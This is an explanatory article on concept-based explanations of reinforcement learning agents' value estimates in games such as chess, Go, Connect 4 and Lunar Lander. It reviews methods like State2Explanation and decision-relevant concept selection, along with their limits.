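# Concept-based explanations of reinforcement learning agents' value functions

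## What a value estimate says and what it leaves out

A concept-based explanation of a value function connects a number that a reinforcement learning agent computes with ideas that people use. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Many agents also learn to estimate how much reward they can still expect from their current situation. In chess, this estimate is a forecast of the result, say 0.3 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). A player who asks why a position is rated 0.3 wants reasons, for instance that White has an extra pawn but an exposed king. Researchers have developed methods for giving such reasons, mostly in board games and simple video games. Some methods take the concepts from human experts, and others search for them inside the agent's neural network.

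### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (in chess, the position and whose turn it is), takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, and moves to a new state. Chance or an opponent may influence which state comes next. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward once for every step of delay.

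The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

The action value, or Q-value, is the same quantity for an agent that first takes a particular action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

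In most board games, the only reward comes at the end and designers don't discount it, so $V$ is the expected result of the game.

An agent with good Q-values needs nothing more in order to act, since it can pick the action with the highest one. That economy is the source of the trouble for anyone who wants reasons. Q-learning, a standard training method, updates its estimate after each step by the rule

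$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $s'$ is the state the agent reached and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Each update folds one more experience into the running number and keeps no trace of what the experience was. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that loses reward for going near a staircase. It learns that another route has higher value. When somebody later asks why it took the detour, the policy holds only the fact that one route scores above the other, and the stairs have dropped out.

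### The network's value and the value after search

Much of this research studies agents based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs, which *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) writes as $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(\mathbf{z}^0)$, where $\mathbf{z}^0$ is the encoded position and $\theta$ is the network's learned parameters. The policy head outputs $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move, and the value head outputs $v$, the expected result. In the Chinese chess agent of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), the value head reduces the board features to 64 numbers, expands these to 256, and feeds them to a single output neuron. The neuron outputs a number between −1 and 1, from the point of view of the side to move.

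The value head is typically trained to minimise the squared difference between its output $v$ and the result of the game. The mean result gives the smallest average squared error, so a well-trained value head outputs the average result of games from similar positions.

AlphaZero does not play on this number alone. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, where earlier chess programs relied on a technique called alpha-beta search, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) explains. The program repeatedly walks down a tree of possible continuations, has the network evaluate a new position at the end of each walk, and updates the average for every move along the way. After $N$ visits to a move, its searched value is

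$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the evaluation at the end of the $i$-th walk, with the signs arranged so that every term takes the same player's side. Suppose, to invent a case, that the network gives 0.2 to the position after a capture. Three further walks turn up a strong reply and return −0.5, −0.9 and −0.8. The searched value is now −0.5, although the network's own value for the position is still 0.2.

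Explaining the network's value does not explain the searched value. The network's value depends on the position on the board and on computations inside the network, which researchers can inspect. The searched value also depends on thousands of positions that never arise in the game. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler made this distinction in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, a 2022 interview in The Gradient. He said that much of the initial evaluation in older versions of the engine Stockfish was wrong, and that the search then corrected the errors. He thought explanations should focus on the evaluation because the search is far too deep for a person to follow. The evaluation is also a better target than it used to be. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) work with a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero that plays at about human master strength from a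 single pass, without search, though they caution that such ratings are based on online blitz games and matches between engines.

Most chess players know values as engine scores in pawns, which engines compute by search. Stockfish uses a version of minimax, which assumes the best reply at every turn, whereas AlphaZero takes averages. A score of +1.0 once meant an advantage worth one pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the score now follows the probability of winning. A score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent at a fixed time control, and 0.0 means that winning and losing are equally likely and a draw is almost certain. The scale can also change between versions. On 1 September 2026 the developers refitted it to about two million games, and a position that used to show 0.78 then showed roughly 1.00, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*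 (2026). Only the display changed, so it would be wrong to explain the extra 0.22 as a larger advantage.

### Different situations behind the same number

On the scale from −1 to 1, the expected result is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss. A dead drawn endgame ($0 - 0 = 0$) therefore has the same value as a wild position in which each side wins half the time ($0.5 - 0.5 = 0$), although a player would treat the two quite differently.

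Some networks distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing. The one that Miłosz and colleagues use outputs separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, which they then combine into a score, the win probability plus half the draw probability. Both positions score 0.5, but their three probabilities differ. During training, Miłosz and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the forecast by its entropy, which is zero for the certain draw and about 0.69 for the even chance, and let the agent vary its moves more when the entropy is high.

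Converting a value into a percentage can hide the draws again. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that prints short explanations of its search statistics. In a game of ultimate tic-tac-toe, the agent converted a score of 0.0809 into an "estimated win probability" of 54.04%. This conversion is right if no game ends in a draw. Ultimate tic-tac-toe can end in a draw, so a score of 0.0809 fits any win probability from about 8% to 54%.

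Discounting can also give different situations the same value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 delayed by five steps contributes $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ to the value, about the same as an immediate reward of 0.59. A delivery robot with a value estimate of 0.59 may therefore be about to finish a small job or be five steps from finishing a larger one.

Two positions can also have the same value for unrelated reasons. In older chess engines, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand as a weighted sum of factors such as material, king safety and the mobility of the pieces. Suppose that in one position White is a pawn up (+1.0) but has an unsafe king (−0.5), while in another material is level (0) but White has a safer king (+0.2) and more active pieces (+0.3). Both sums are +0.5, but advice that suits the first position, such as trading pieces to shelter the king, may lose the advantage in the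 second. A learned value head has no list of terms that anyone could print to see this difference, as they could with a hand-written evaluation. Returning to hand-written evaluations would be a poor remedy because, according to Sadler, they were often wrong and the engines owed their strength to search.

### What the values alone cannot reveal

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) formalised this kind of ambiguity. They wanted to explain an action by its intended outcome, meaning the future states that the agent's estimate is based on. They proved that when a problem has several optimal policies, no post hoc method (one applied after training) can recover the intended outcome from the values.

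The proof is a small example. From a starting state $s_0$, action $a_0$ leads up to $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads down to $s_2$, without reward. In $s_1$, action $a_0$ earns 2 and $a_1$ earns 1. In $s_2$ the rewards are the other way round. Outcomes are certain and there is no discount. An agent that plays well can therefore earn 2 by going up and then choosing $a_0$, or by going down and then choosing $a_1$, and

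$$Q^*(s_0,a_0) = Q^*(s_0,a_1) = 2$$

where the star marks the values under optimal play. The value of $s_0$ is 2 either way, so nobody can infer from it which path the agent expects to follow. The example assumes an agent that stores its Q-values in a table, learns by Q-learning with some random exploration, and breaks ties arbitrarily. Yau and colleagues add that the same reasoning covers $V$ and other value-based methods.

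The theorem rules out inferring an agent's intentions from its output with confidence, but it rules out less than its wording might suggest. The counterexample shows that no method is guaranteed to work on every problem of this type, though a method may still work on some of them. Someone who has the whole table and knows the rules of the environment can trace both paths and report the tie. The proof also covers only one kind of explanation, the states that the agent expects to reach, and Yau and colleagues state that they do not try to understand the internal computations behind a Q-value. Methods that look for concepts in a network's inner layers use information outside the theorem's scope.

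One could also run the trained agent forward and watch where it goes. Yau and colleagues object that this shows what the agent does, which may differ from what it learned in training, for example when the training data were skewed. They instead learn a second table during training, the belief map $\mathbf{H}$, which records how often the agent expects to visit each state-action pair. Multiplying these expected visits by the rewards and summing the results gives the Q-value. In the example above, both actions at $s_0$ still have a Q-value of 2, but the map for $a_0$ contains a visit to $s_1$ and the map for $a_1$ a visit to $s_2$. In blackjack, the map of an agent trained on a small, fixed set of games showed that it overestimated how often it would go bust, which explains why it tended to stop early.

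The map is guaranteed to match the Q-value exactly only for tables that start at zero, so deep networks have no such guarantee. A map over every state is also impractical in a game like chess. Yau and colleagues suggest keeping the map over a small set of concepts instead, so an explanation might be that a move will lead to a pinned knight.

### How people read raw values

Two earlier studies give some idea of how people interpret the raw numbers. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, tested PolicyExplainer, an interface that displays Q-values beside pictures of the state and answers questions about the agent's choices. Ten computer science students with little or no background in reinforcement learning explored it freely while thinking aloud. Four found the Q-values for certain actions intuitive. One, looking at a taxi that has to fetch a passenger on a grid, worked out that two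 moves scored slightly below the best because each would take an extra step.

The taxi example is easy to interpret because each step subtracts one point, so the gap between two values is roughly the number of wasted steps, and the students had the map in front of them. No one tested whether the values improved anyone's understanding. In another of the paper's examples, a robot that can carry two boxes has learned to carry only one at a time. Its Q-values are slightly lower for picking up the second box, which confirms the odd preference but doesn't explain it. When Mishra and colleagues showed three HIV researchers a version of the system that recommends drugs, one researcher suggested displaying confidence values instead of Q-values.

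Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked 81 people online to predict whether an agent on a grid would go up or down on its way to a goal. Some of the coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, and participants had to work out which. After each round, one group read a comparison of average Q-values, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. A second group saw a heatmap of values, and a third saw only the correct answer. The fourth read an "experiential" explanation, a sentence that named the source of reward or danger, for instance that the lower route passed close to dangerous blue obstacles. The researchers set up the first round so that everyone guessed wrong, and they scored only the next two.

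| Explanation | Both predictions right | Comments judged to find it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.71% | 80.95% |
| Average Q-values | 66.67% | 47.62% |
| Heatmap of values | 63.16% | 31.58% |
| None | 55.00% | – |

In the experiential group, 18 of 21 people predicted correctly, against 14 of 21 in the Q-value group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant difference in prediction was between experiential explanations and none. People also rated the experiential sentences as significantly easier to understand than the Q-values, at 4.38 against 3.28 out of 5. The task favoured the sentences, however, because they named the object that participants had to identify. Perhaps more telling, Alabdulkarim and colleagues found from participants' comments that only 28% of the Q-value group drew on the kind of information their explanation offered, and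 many relied on what they had seen the agent do before. Both studies are small and use simple worlds, so they support only a modest conclusion. Raw values can be of some use to a newcomer, particularly where one unit has an obvious meaning, but people seem to do little with them when it has none.

### From a higher value to a captured queen

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested concept-based explanations with users in Connect 4 and the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. Their paper, *State2Explanation*, uses a chess example to contrast a value estimate with a concept. An agent may prefer a move because it has a "higher Q-value". By the paper's definition, that phrase is not a concept, since it only repeats what the agent is built to maximise. A chess expert might translate it as "capturing a queen", which belongs to the game, recurs in many positions and bears on winning.

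The translation gives a listener something to check on the board and look for in the next game. It can also distinguish positions with the same value, such as the two at +0.5. But unlike the bare number, it can give the wrong reason for the value. If a move captures the queen and also begins a forced checkmate, the agent's value may be high because of the mate. "It captures the queen" would then be true of the move but would not explain the value. An explanation is faithful if it names what the agent's output depends on, which a listener cannot determine by looking at the board.

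## Defining concepts with domain experts and attaching them to moves

A chess expert can explain a high value as "capturing a queen" only if that concept is on the list of concepts an explanation may use. In early methods, the people who built or used the agent wrote this list.

### Translating states into a user's terms

An early proposal came from van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, traps and a monster. The agent works with coordinates, a few flags for neighbouring tiles and numerical rewards, whereas a user would rather hear about the monster. The proposal therefore adds two translations to the Markov decision process:

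$$k: S \to C \qquad\qquad t: C \times A \to \Pr(O)$$

The function $k$ turns a state into yes-or-no descriptions such as "next to a trap". The function $t$ gives the probability of each outcome of an action, such as reaching the goal or ending up beside the monster. A developer marks each outcome as good or bad. Both functions can consist of classifiers, small models that each learn to recognise one description. The agent never uses either function and learns from the original states and rewards.

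A user can then ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The system answers by building a policy for the user's alternative out of the agent's own action values:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Here $Q_t$ holds the learned values and $Q_I$ is a bonus that makes the agent prefer the actions in the question. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the learned policy. The system simulates both policies, translates every step into descriptions, and reports those that occur only on the agent's path. In a hypothetical case, the agent's path yields "next to the forest", "in the forest" and "at the goal", and the alternative yields "next to the forest" and "next to the monster". The answer would include "in the forest" and "at the goal" but leave out "next to the forest", which occurs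 on both paths.

This kind of answer describes what the agent expects to happen, but not how much each event contributes to the value. There is also little evidence that people want it. In a pilot survey, 82 people compared sample explanations and tended to prefer those about a whole strategy to those about a single action. Van der Waa and colleagues caution that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid.

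Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, doubted that developers can always mark the outcomes of individual actions as good or bad, and pointed out that a developer's vocabulary may differ from a user's. In their method, a concept is any fact about a state that a user thinks might affect what an action does or costs. One of their examples uses *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game in which the agent jumps over a skull on its way to a key. If the user asks why the agent doesn't just walk left, the explanation is that walking left has an unmet precondition, that there is no skull on the left. If the user asks why it doesn't attack the skull (a move the researchers added for illustration), the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

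To find a missing precondition, the system lists every concept absent from the state where the action failed. It then samples nearby states and removes any listed concept that is also absent from a state where the action succeeds, since the action evidently doesn't need it. If no concepts remain, the user's vocabulary is too small to explain the failure, and the system reports this instead of giving a poor explanation.

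The cost answers rest on a minimum. For a set of concepts $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and an action $a$, the system estimates

$$\mathcal{C}^{abs}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a) = \min\{\mathcal{C}(s,a) : c_1,\dots,c_k \text{ all hold in } s\}$$

The system uses the lowest-cost case it finds, which justifies the words "at least", but it checks only a sample of states and might miss a case with a lower cost.

Sreedharan and colleagues also compute how confident the system should be in each answer. If an action doesn't need a concept, the concept should appear in states where the action succeeds about as often as it appears anywhere. Suppose a concept holds in half of all states. Seeing it in ten successful states in a row multiplies the odds that the action needs it by $2^{10} = 1024$. If the concept held in 95% of states, the factor would be only about 1.7. In the tests, the system identified the right precondition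 or cost every time, but for one failed action in *Montezuma's Revenge* it gave the right precondition a probability of only 0.511, because the concept was so common.

Explanations based on preconditions and action costs suit puzzles and platform games better than chess. Chess players seldom need to know why a move is illegal, and legal moves have no individual costs because the only reward comes at the end of the game. Players usually want to know why one legal move leads to a better position than another, and explaining that requires a broader definition of a concept.

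### Three conditions and three hard cases

Das and colleagues define a concept-based explanation as a description, in words, of an action in a particular state, using concepts that connect the action to the goal of the task. A concept must be grounded in human knowledge of the domain, so they reject "higher Q-value". It must also relate to the goal, by helping or hindering it, and be general enough to apply to many states and actions. "Checkmate" is general in this sense, unlike a list of every piece on the board with its square.

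The concept "knight on a4" is grounded, because players talk this way, and general, because a knight can stand on a4 in countless positions. Das and colleagues reject it because, by itself, it has no stated connection with winning. But a knight on a4 is at the edge of the board and attacks only four squares, while a knight in the centre attacks eight. Describing the same piece as "a knight with little mobility" would make the concept acceptable, since mobility affects the result. An expert who proposes a concept therefore has to describe it in a way that shows its connection with the goal.

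"King safety" meets all three conditions, because the game is won by checkmate, but it is hard to measure. Two strong players can agree that it matters and still disagree about whether a particular king is safe, and the conditions give them no threshold. Its connection with the goal also changes during the game. An exposed king is usually a liability while the queens are on the board, but moving the king to the centre often helps in an endgame with few pieces left. An explanation that mentions only "king safety" leaves the listener to work out which of these applies.

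The hardest case is a quiet move that prepares a later one. Das and colleagues imagine a pawn moving to d5 so that the player can capture a rook two moves later. Their definition doesn't cover the pawn move because it affects the goal only through a later move. They allow a move to have no concepts and leave such cases to future work.

This is a serious gap when explaining values, because an agent that foresees the capture already rates the pawn move highly and the explanation cannot account for that rating. The problem may be common in practice. Das and colleagues labelled 327,638 moves by an expert Connect 4 agent, and 160,242 of them (49%) matched no concept and were labelled "neutral". Some of these moves probably made little difference, but others may have prepared a win several turns ahead, and the "neutral" label does not distinguish between them.

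The definition allows a concept to cover a series of actions when a single action is too brief to be meaningful. For example, a robot arm may need to send its motors many commands to perform "rotate wrist".

### How experts supply concepts

The most convenient source of concept labels is a rule that computes the concept from the state. In Connect 4, where players drop tokens into columns and try to line up four, a program can check whether the last token blocked an opponent's three-in-a-row. Chess researchers can use existing functions from the chess engine Stockfish. A rule can label millions of positions with little effort, and anyone can check the labels by hand. But rules only work for concepts that someone can define. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), a study of Go programs, includes rules for some board patterns but none for vaguer ideas such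 as *sente* (holding the initiative) and influence (the effect of stones on distant parts of the board).

When nobody can write a rule for a concept, people can still describe it and label examples. Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students to play two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and to name the concepts that seemed relevant to particular actions. In one variant, a switch reduced the penalty for pushing. In the other, the penalty was higher when pushing from certain cells. Six students produced 25 distinct concepts for the switch variant, and seven produced 38 for the cell variant. The researchers kept the concepts that occurred often enough in the game, 18 for the first variant and 32 for the second, and trained a classifier for each concept, with an average accuracy above 99%. The accuracy makes the approach look slightly better than it is, because the researchers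 had turned the students' descriptions into scripts that generated the positive and negative examples, so these concepts could be written as rules. Labels that people assign one by one to ideas like influence would be slower to collect and less consistent.

Game commentary can supply concepts without anyone having to define them. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) uses 10,000 Go games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service on which stronger players review weaker players' games move by move. The researchers took a Go vocabulary from the web, found the 30 terms that reviewers used most, and recorded which of them appeared in each comment. The concepts can therefore include terms that no rule captures.

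Concept labels taken from commentary are noisy. A reviewer may mention a pattern because the player should have made it, or leave an obvious one unmentioned. Fluent use of the terms also doesn't prove that the reason given is correct. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) reports that earlier work on language models that play Go found that a suitable move can come with misused terms and an inaccurate explanation. Commentary is therefore a better guide to which concepts players care about than to which one applies to a given move.

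Each of these efforts produced a vocabulary for one game, but Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2021) built one for many games in *General Board Game Concepts*. Their software, Ludii, describes each board game as a combination of building blocks called ludemes, such as a hexagonal board, a sliding move or a rule for winning. Ludii derives a game's concepts from its ludemes. For instance, it marks a game with "hop capture" if the game's description contains a hopping move that removes a piece. Version 1.2.0 had 428 concepts in seven categories, including equipment, rules and mathematics, with names close to those players and designers use. Some concepts are binary, like the presence of chance, and others are numbers, like the size of the board.

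Ludii can attach concepts to a whole game, a position or a single move. It reads some of them from the rules and estimates others by playing the game many times. In Havannah, a player wins by connecting parts of the edge or by closing a loop, and 73% of 10,000 games played with random moves ended with a loop. Piette and colleagues note that such figures depend on who is playing, so this one applies to random players and may not be a good guide to how skilled players win.

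They suggest explaining an agent's strategy by correlating the concepts of its moves with those of the positions in which it makes them, but they don't test the idea. Much of the vocabulary would not help explain a value estimate. A Hex board has hexagonal cells in every position, so "hexagonal tiling" cannot explain why one position is better than another. A concept like "capture" can help explain such differences because it applies to only some moves. The shared vocabulary is more useful for comparing games, or for checking whether an explanation method that works in one game has the terms it needs in another.

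### Strategies that take several moves

A king attack builds up over several moves, so a single position may not reveal it. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, describe such strategies by movement. They build on the theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a region in a space whose axes are qualities that people understand. Red, for example, is a region in a space of hue, brightness and saturation.

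Their chess space has seven axes: material, mobility, vulnerability, control, flow (how well the pieces coordinate), pressure and space. A program computes most of these from simple counts. Mobility is the number of legal moves, and control is the influence over the four central squares. Each position is a point in this space, and a game is a path through the points, with separate paths for White's and Black's sides. The three strategies, King Attack, Positional Sacrifice and Space Domination, are regions that the researchers placed by hand. The system recognises a strategy when the path stays inside its region for consecutive moves and gets closer to its centre. If the centre of a region lay at a pressure of 0.8, a run of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 would count towards recognition, but a drop from 0.75 to 0.6 would not.

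In a 1962 game between Mikhail Tal and Hans-Joachim Hecht, White's path came close to the King Attack region after move 15 and stayed inside it for three moves, during which expert commentators described an assault. In a 1961 game against Luděk Pachman, Tigran Petrosian gave up material, and his path stayed in the Positional Sacrifice region for two moves.

Banaee and Lowry give only these two recognition examples, and they describe the boundaries as heuristic and the validation as qualitative. They also define a king attack inconsistently, first describing it as having low vulnerability and later requiring high vulnerability. The method partly accounts for the quiet pawn move, because the pawn move and the capture would lie on the same path. However, it can recognise the plan only once the path has taken shape, whereas an agent's value may rise as soon as the pawn reaches d5. The space also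 has no axis for the agent's value, so it describes the course of a game but not how an agent evaluates it.

### How State2Explanation matches a move with a sentence

Das and colleagues put their definition to work in State2Explanation, a system that takes a move and retrieves a sentence about it. For Connect 4 they used five concepts, based on published strategies for the game:

- a win with four in a row
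- blocking an opponent's win
- creating a three-in-a-row
- creating a three-in-a-row that the opponent has already blocked
- dominating the centre

A move can have more than one concept, and there are nine possible sets of concepts, counting the neutral label. Each set has one fixed sentence, such as "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance". The researchers generated games with an expert agent and used rules to assign a set to each move.

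The system learns from pairs of a move and a sentence. A pair is aligned if the sentence is the right one for the move. For every aligned pair in Connect 4, Das and colleagues made eight misaligned pairs, one with each of the other sentences. For Lunar Lander, which has 13 possible sets, they picked five wrong sentences at random for each move.

| | Connect 4 | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned pairs | 327,638 | 323,507 |
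| Misaligned pairs | 2,621,104 | 1,617,535 |
| Total | 2,948,742 | 1,941,042 |

Two networks then place moves and sentences in a common space, called a joint embedding. One network receives the board before and after the move, along with whose turn it is and whether the game is over. In Connect 4 it reduces all this to 16 numbers. The other network reads the sentence word by word and also produces 16 numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that a move ends up close to its own sentence and away from the rest. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

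$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\lVert s_i - e_i\rVert - y_i\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the point for the move, $e_i$ the point for the sentence, and $\lVert s_i - e_i\rVert$ the distance between them. The label $y_i$ is 0 for an aligned pair and 1 for a misaligned one. Suppose a move blocks an opponent's win, and the half-trained networks give these invented distances to four of the nine sentences:

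| Sentence | $y$ | Distance | (Distance − $y$)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the opponent from a win | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Creates a three-in-a-row | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Provides center dominance | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Leads to a four-in-a-row win | 1 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

The mean loss is 0.145. Most of it comes from the three-in-a-row sentence, which is wrong but almost as close as the right one, so the next training step will mainly push that sentence away. The last row also adds a little loss, even though its sentence is wrong and already far away. Das and colleagues write that training maximises the distance for misaligned pairs, but under this formula their loss is lowest at a distance of exactly 1 and rises beyond it.

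After training, the system explains a new move by measuring its distance to every sentence and returning the nearest. In the example, it would return the sentence about the block, at a distance of 0.2. If that distance had been 0.35, it would have returned the sentence about three-in-a-row instead. Because the system only chooses among the nine sentences, it can't give any other reason for a move.

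Das and colleagues measured how often the system retrieved the right sentence for moves it had not seen in training. Over five training runs, average recall was 88% in Connect 4 and nearly 100% in Lunar Lander. Most of the Connect 4 errors involved blocked wins and blocked three-in-a-rows. The researchers suggest this may be because these occur on a greater variety of boards. When the system labelled moves for a Connect 4 agent that was still learning, it was right 86.1% of the time.

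The 88% accuracy is a real achievement, but calling every move neutral would be right about 49% of the time if the test moves had the same mix as the whole set. The Lunar Lander result is less impressive than it looks, because the network has little left to infer. Apart from the landing itself, the possible sets differ only in which legs touch the ground and which kind of fuel the lander saves, and the network receives the leg contacts and the engine in use as inputs.

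In both games, the researchers' rules also determine the right answer, so running the rules directly would give perfect recall. The embedding would be useful in a domain where people have labelled some examples but nobody can write the rules, and neither game tests that case. Recall also doesn't measure whether a sentence gives the agent's own reason for the move, because the networks take the board as input, not the agent's values or activations.

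State2Explanation can also influence the values through the rewards. During training, the agent can receive a bonus when the retrieved sentence names a concept. In Connect 4, the bonus was 1 point for a three-in-a-row or for the centre, 5 for a block and 10 for a win. Das and colleagues tried this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. With the bonuses, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate. An agent trained this way learns to predict the bonuses along with the result, so its value depends on blocks and three-in-a-rows partly because its designers rewarded them.

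### Shortening the explanation

In Lunar Lander, the problem was instead that the explanations were repetitive. Das and colleagues took the game's eight concepts from its reward function, which gives points for approaching the centre of the landing pad, slowing down and staying level, among other things. Every labelled step except the final landing (99.7% of the data) received all three of these concepts, so a user stepping through a flight would read almost the same sentence hundreds of times.

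Information filtering removes the concepts that aren't urgent. An expert watches flights by a trained agent and looks for turning points, the values at which the agent starts to correct its course. In one flight, the agent began firing its left engine once its horizontal position exceeded 0.15, so the explanation mentions the centre only beyond that point. For tilt, the expert chose limits of −0.05 and 0.01. After filtering, an explanation that gave position, speed and tilt as reasons for firing an engine might give only speed and tilt, or speed alone. Das and colleagues checked how the share of filtered concepts changed with each threshold and found that their choices were near the bend of the curve, where a higher threshold stops making much difference. They acknowledge that this only partly supports the thresholds, and that testing them properly would take more user studies.

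Temporal grouping merges repeated explanations over time. If the lander alternates between its left and right engines for four steps to reduce tilt, the system replaces four sentences with one: "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". Connect 4 needs neither technique, because its moves are few and distinct. In the researchers' user study of Lunar Lander, the results favoured sentences processed with both techniques.

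Filtering by hand depends on how well an expert can spot turning points, and it must be repeated for every new game. The Lunar Lander data also suggest a more general test. A concept that holds at nearly every step cannot explain why the agent treats one step differently from another, even if it fits the three conditions well.

### Selecting concepts by the decisions they separate

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, turned a test of this kind into an algorithm. They work with agents that choose actions from concepts alone, so a poor choice of concepts directly harms the agent's play. Starting from a list of $K$ candidate concepts, each true or false in every state, the algorithm picks at most $k$. Write $g_c(s)$ for the pattern of true and false that the chosen concepts give in state $s$. Two states with the same pattern look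 identical to the agent. The chosen concepts should therefore satisfy

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,\cdot) \neq Q^{\pi^*}(s',\cdot) \;\Rightarrow\; g_c(s) \neq g_c(s')$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy for an agent that sees the full state. In words, if any action has different values in two states, some chosen concept must distinguish them. A concept matters if dropping it would merge two such states.

Few sets of concepts satisfy this perfectly, so Raman and colleagues measure how badly a set fails. They take the largest difference in action value between two states, and then the worst such difference among the states that the concepts merge:

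$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \left|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\right| \qquad \epsilon(g_c) = \max_{g_c(s)=g_c(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

They illustrate the idea with four states in a ring. The agent can move left, stay, or move right, and it earns 1 for each step that it starts in state 1 or 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. It may use only one concept, either "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by 3". A discount factor of 0.9 reproduces the scores in the paper and gives these action values:

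| State | Even | Divisible by 3 | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | no | yes | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | yes | no | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The concept "even" merges state 1 with state 3 and state 2 with state 4. The merged rows are identical, so the error is 0, and the agent can still play perfectly by staying on odd numbers and moving off even ones. The concept "divisible by 3" merges states 1, 2 and 4. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in state 2, so the error is 1.9. The agent has to do the same thing in all three states, so its best option is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3, even though it should stay in state 1. Its average value falls from 9.5 to about 9.1.

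By a theorem about merged states, an agent that uses the concepts loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value compared with the best policy. This bound is too loose to be much use for predicting the actual loss. In the ring it comes to $2 \times 1.9 / 0.01 = 380$, while the actual loss is never more than 0.9 and no state is worth more than 10. But a smaller error $\epsilon$ gives a tighter bound, which justifies looking for concepts that make the error small.

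Finding the best set is computationally hard because the number of possible sets grows very quickly with the number of candidates. The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), searches with a standard optimisation program. The program minimises the total difference $D_{s,s'}$ over all pairs of states that remain merged, and it must separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the best policy chooses different actions. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS achieves the smallest possible $\epsilon$ when an extra constraint makes the program separate pairs strictly in order of their difference. They dropped this constraint in the experiments because the agents did better without it, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

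A variant, DRS-log, allows for mistakes in recognising the concepts. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, a concept that should distinguish two states will do so in about 90.5% of cases, because the classifier's outputs for the two states differ when both are right or both are wrong. At 85% accuracy, the figure falls to 74.5%.

The experiments covered five tasks: balancing a pole, finding a key and opening a door on a grid, two Atari games (*Pong* and *Boxing*), and dosing insulin for a simulated patient. In each task, DRS chose a quarter of the candidate concepts. The comparison methods chose concepts at random, by how evenly they split the states, or by how much they reduced the spread of Q-values. With perfect concept recognition, DRS produced the best agent in four of the five tasks, with a reward higher than the best alternative's by 159% with the pole, 44% with insulin, 28% on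 the grid and 5% in *Boxing*. It did poorly in *Pong*. With imperfect recognition, tested on every task but insulin, DRS and DRS-log were the best or close to the best achievable in all four.

On the grid, DRS kept an average of three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which neither the even-split method nor the Q-value method selected. This makes sense to a human reader because an agent must know which way it is facing to decide whether to turn.

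Raman and colleagues also tested whether automatic selection could match human choices on a set of bird photographs with 312 candidate concepts, of which researchers usually keep 112. Both DRS and the simple method that looks for even splits picked the same 112, so this is a weak test of DRS in particular.

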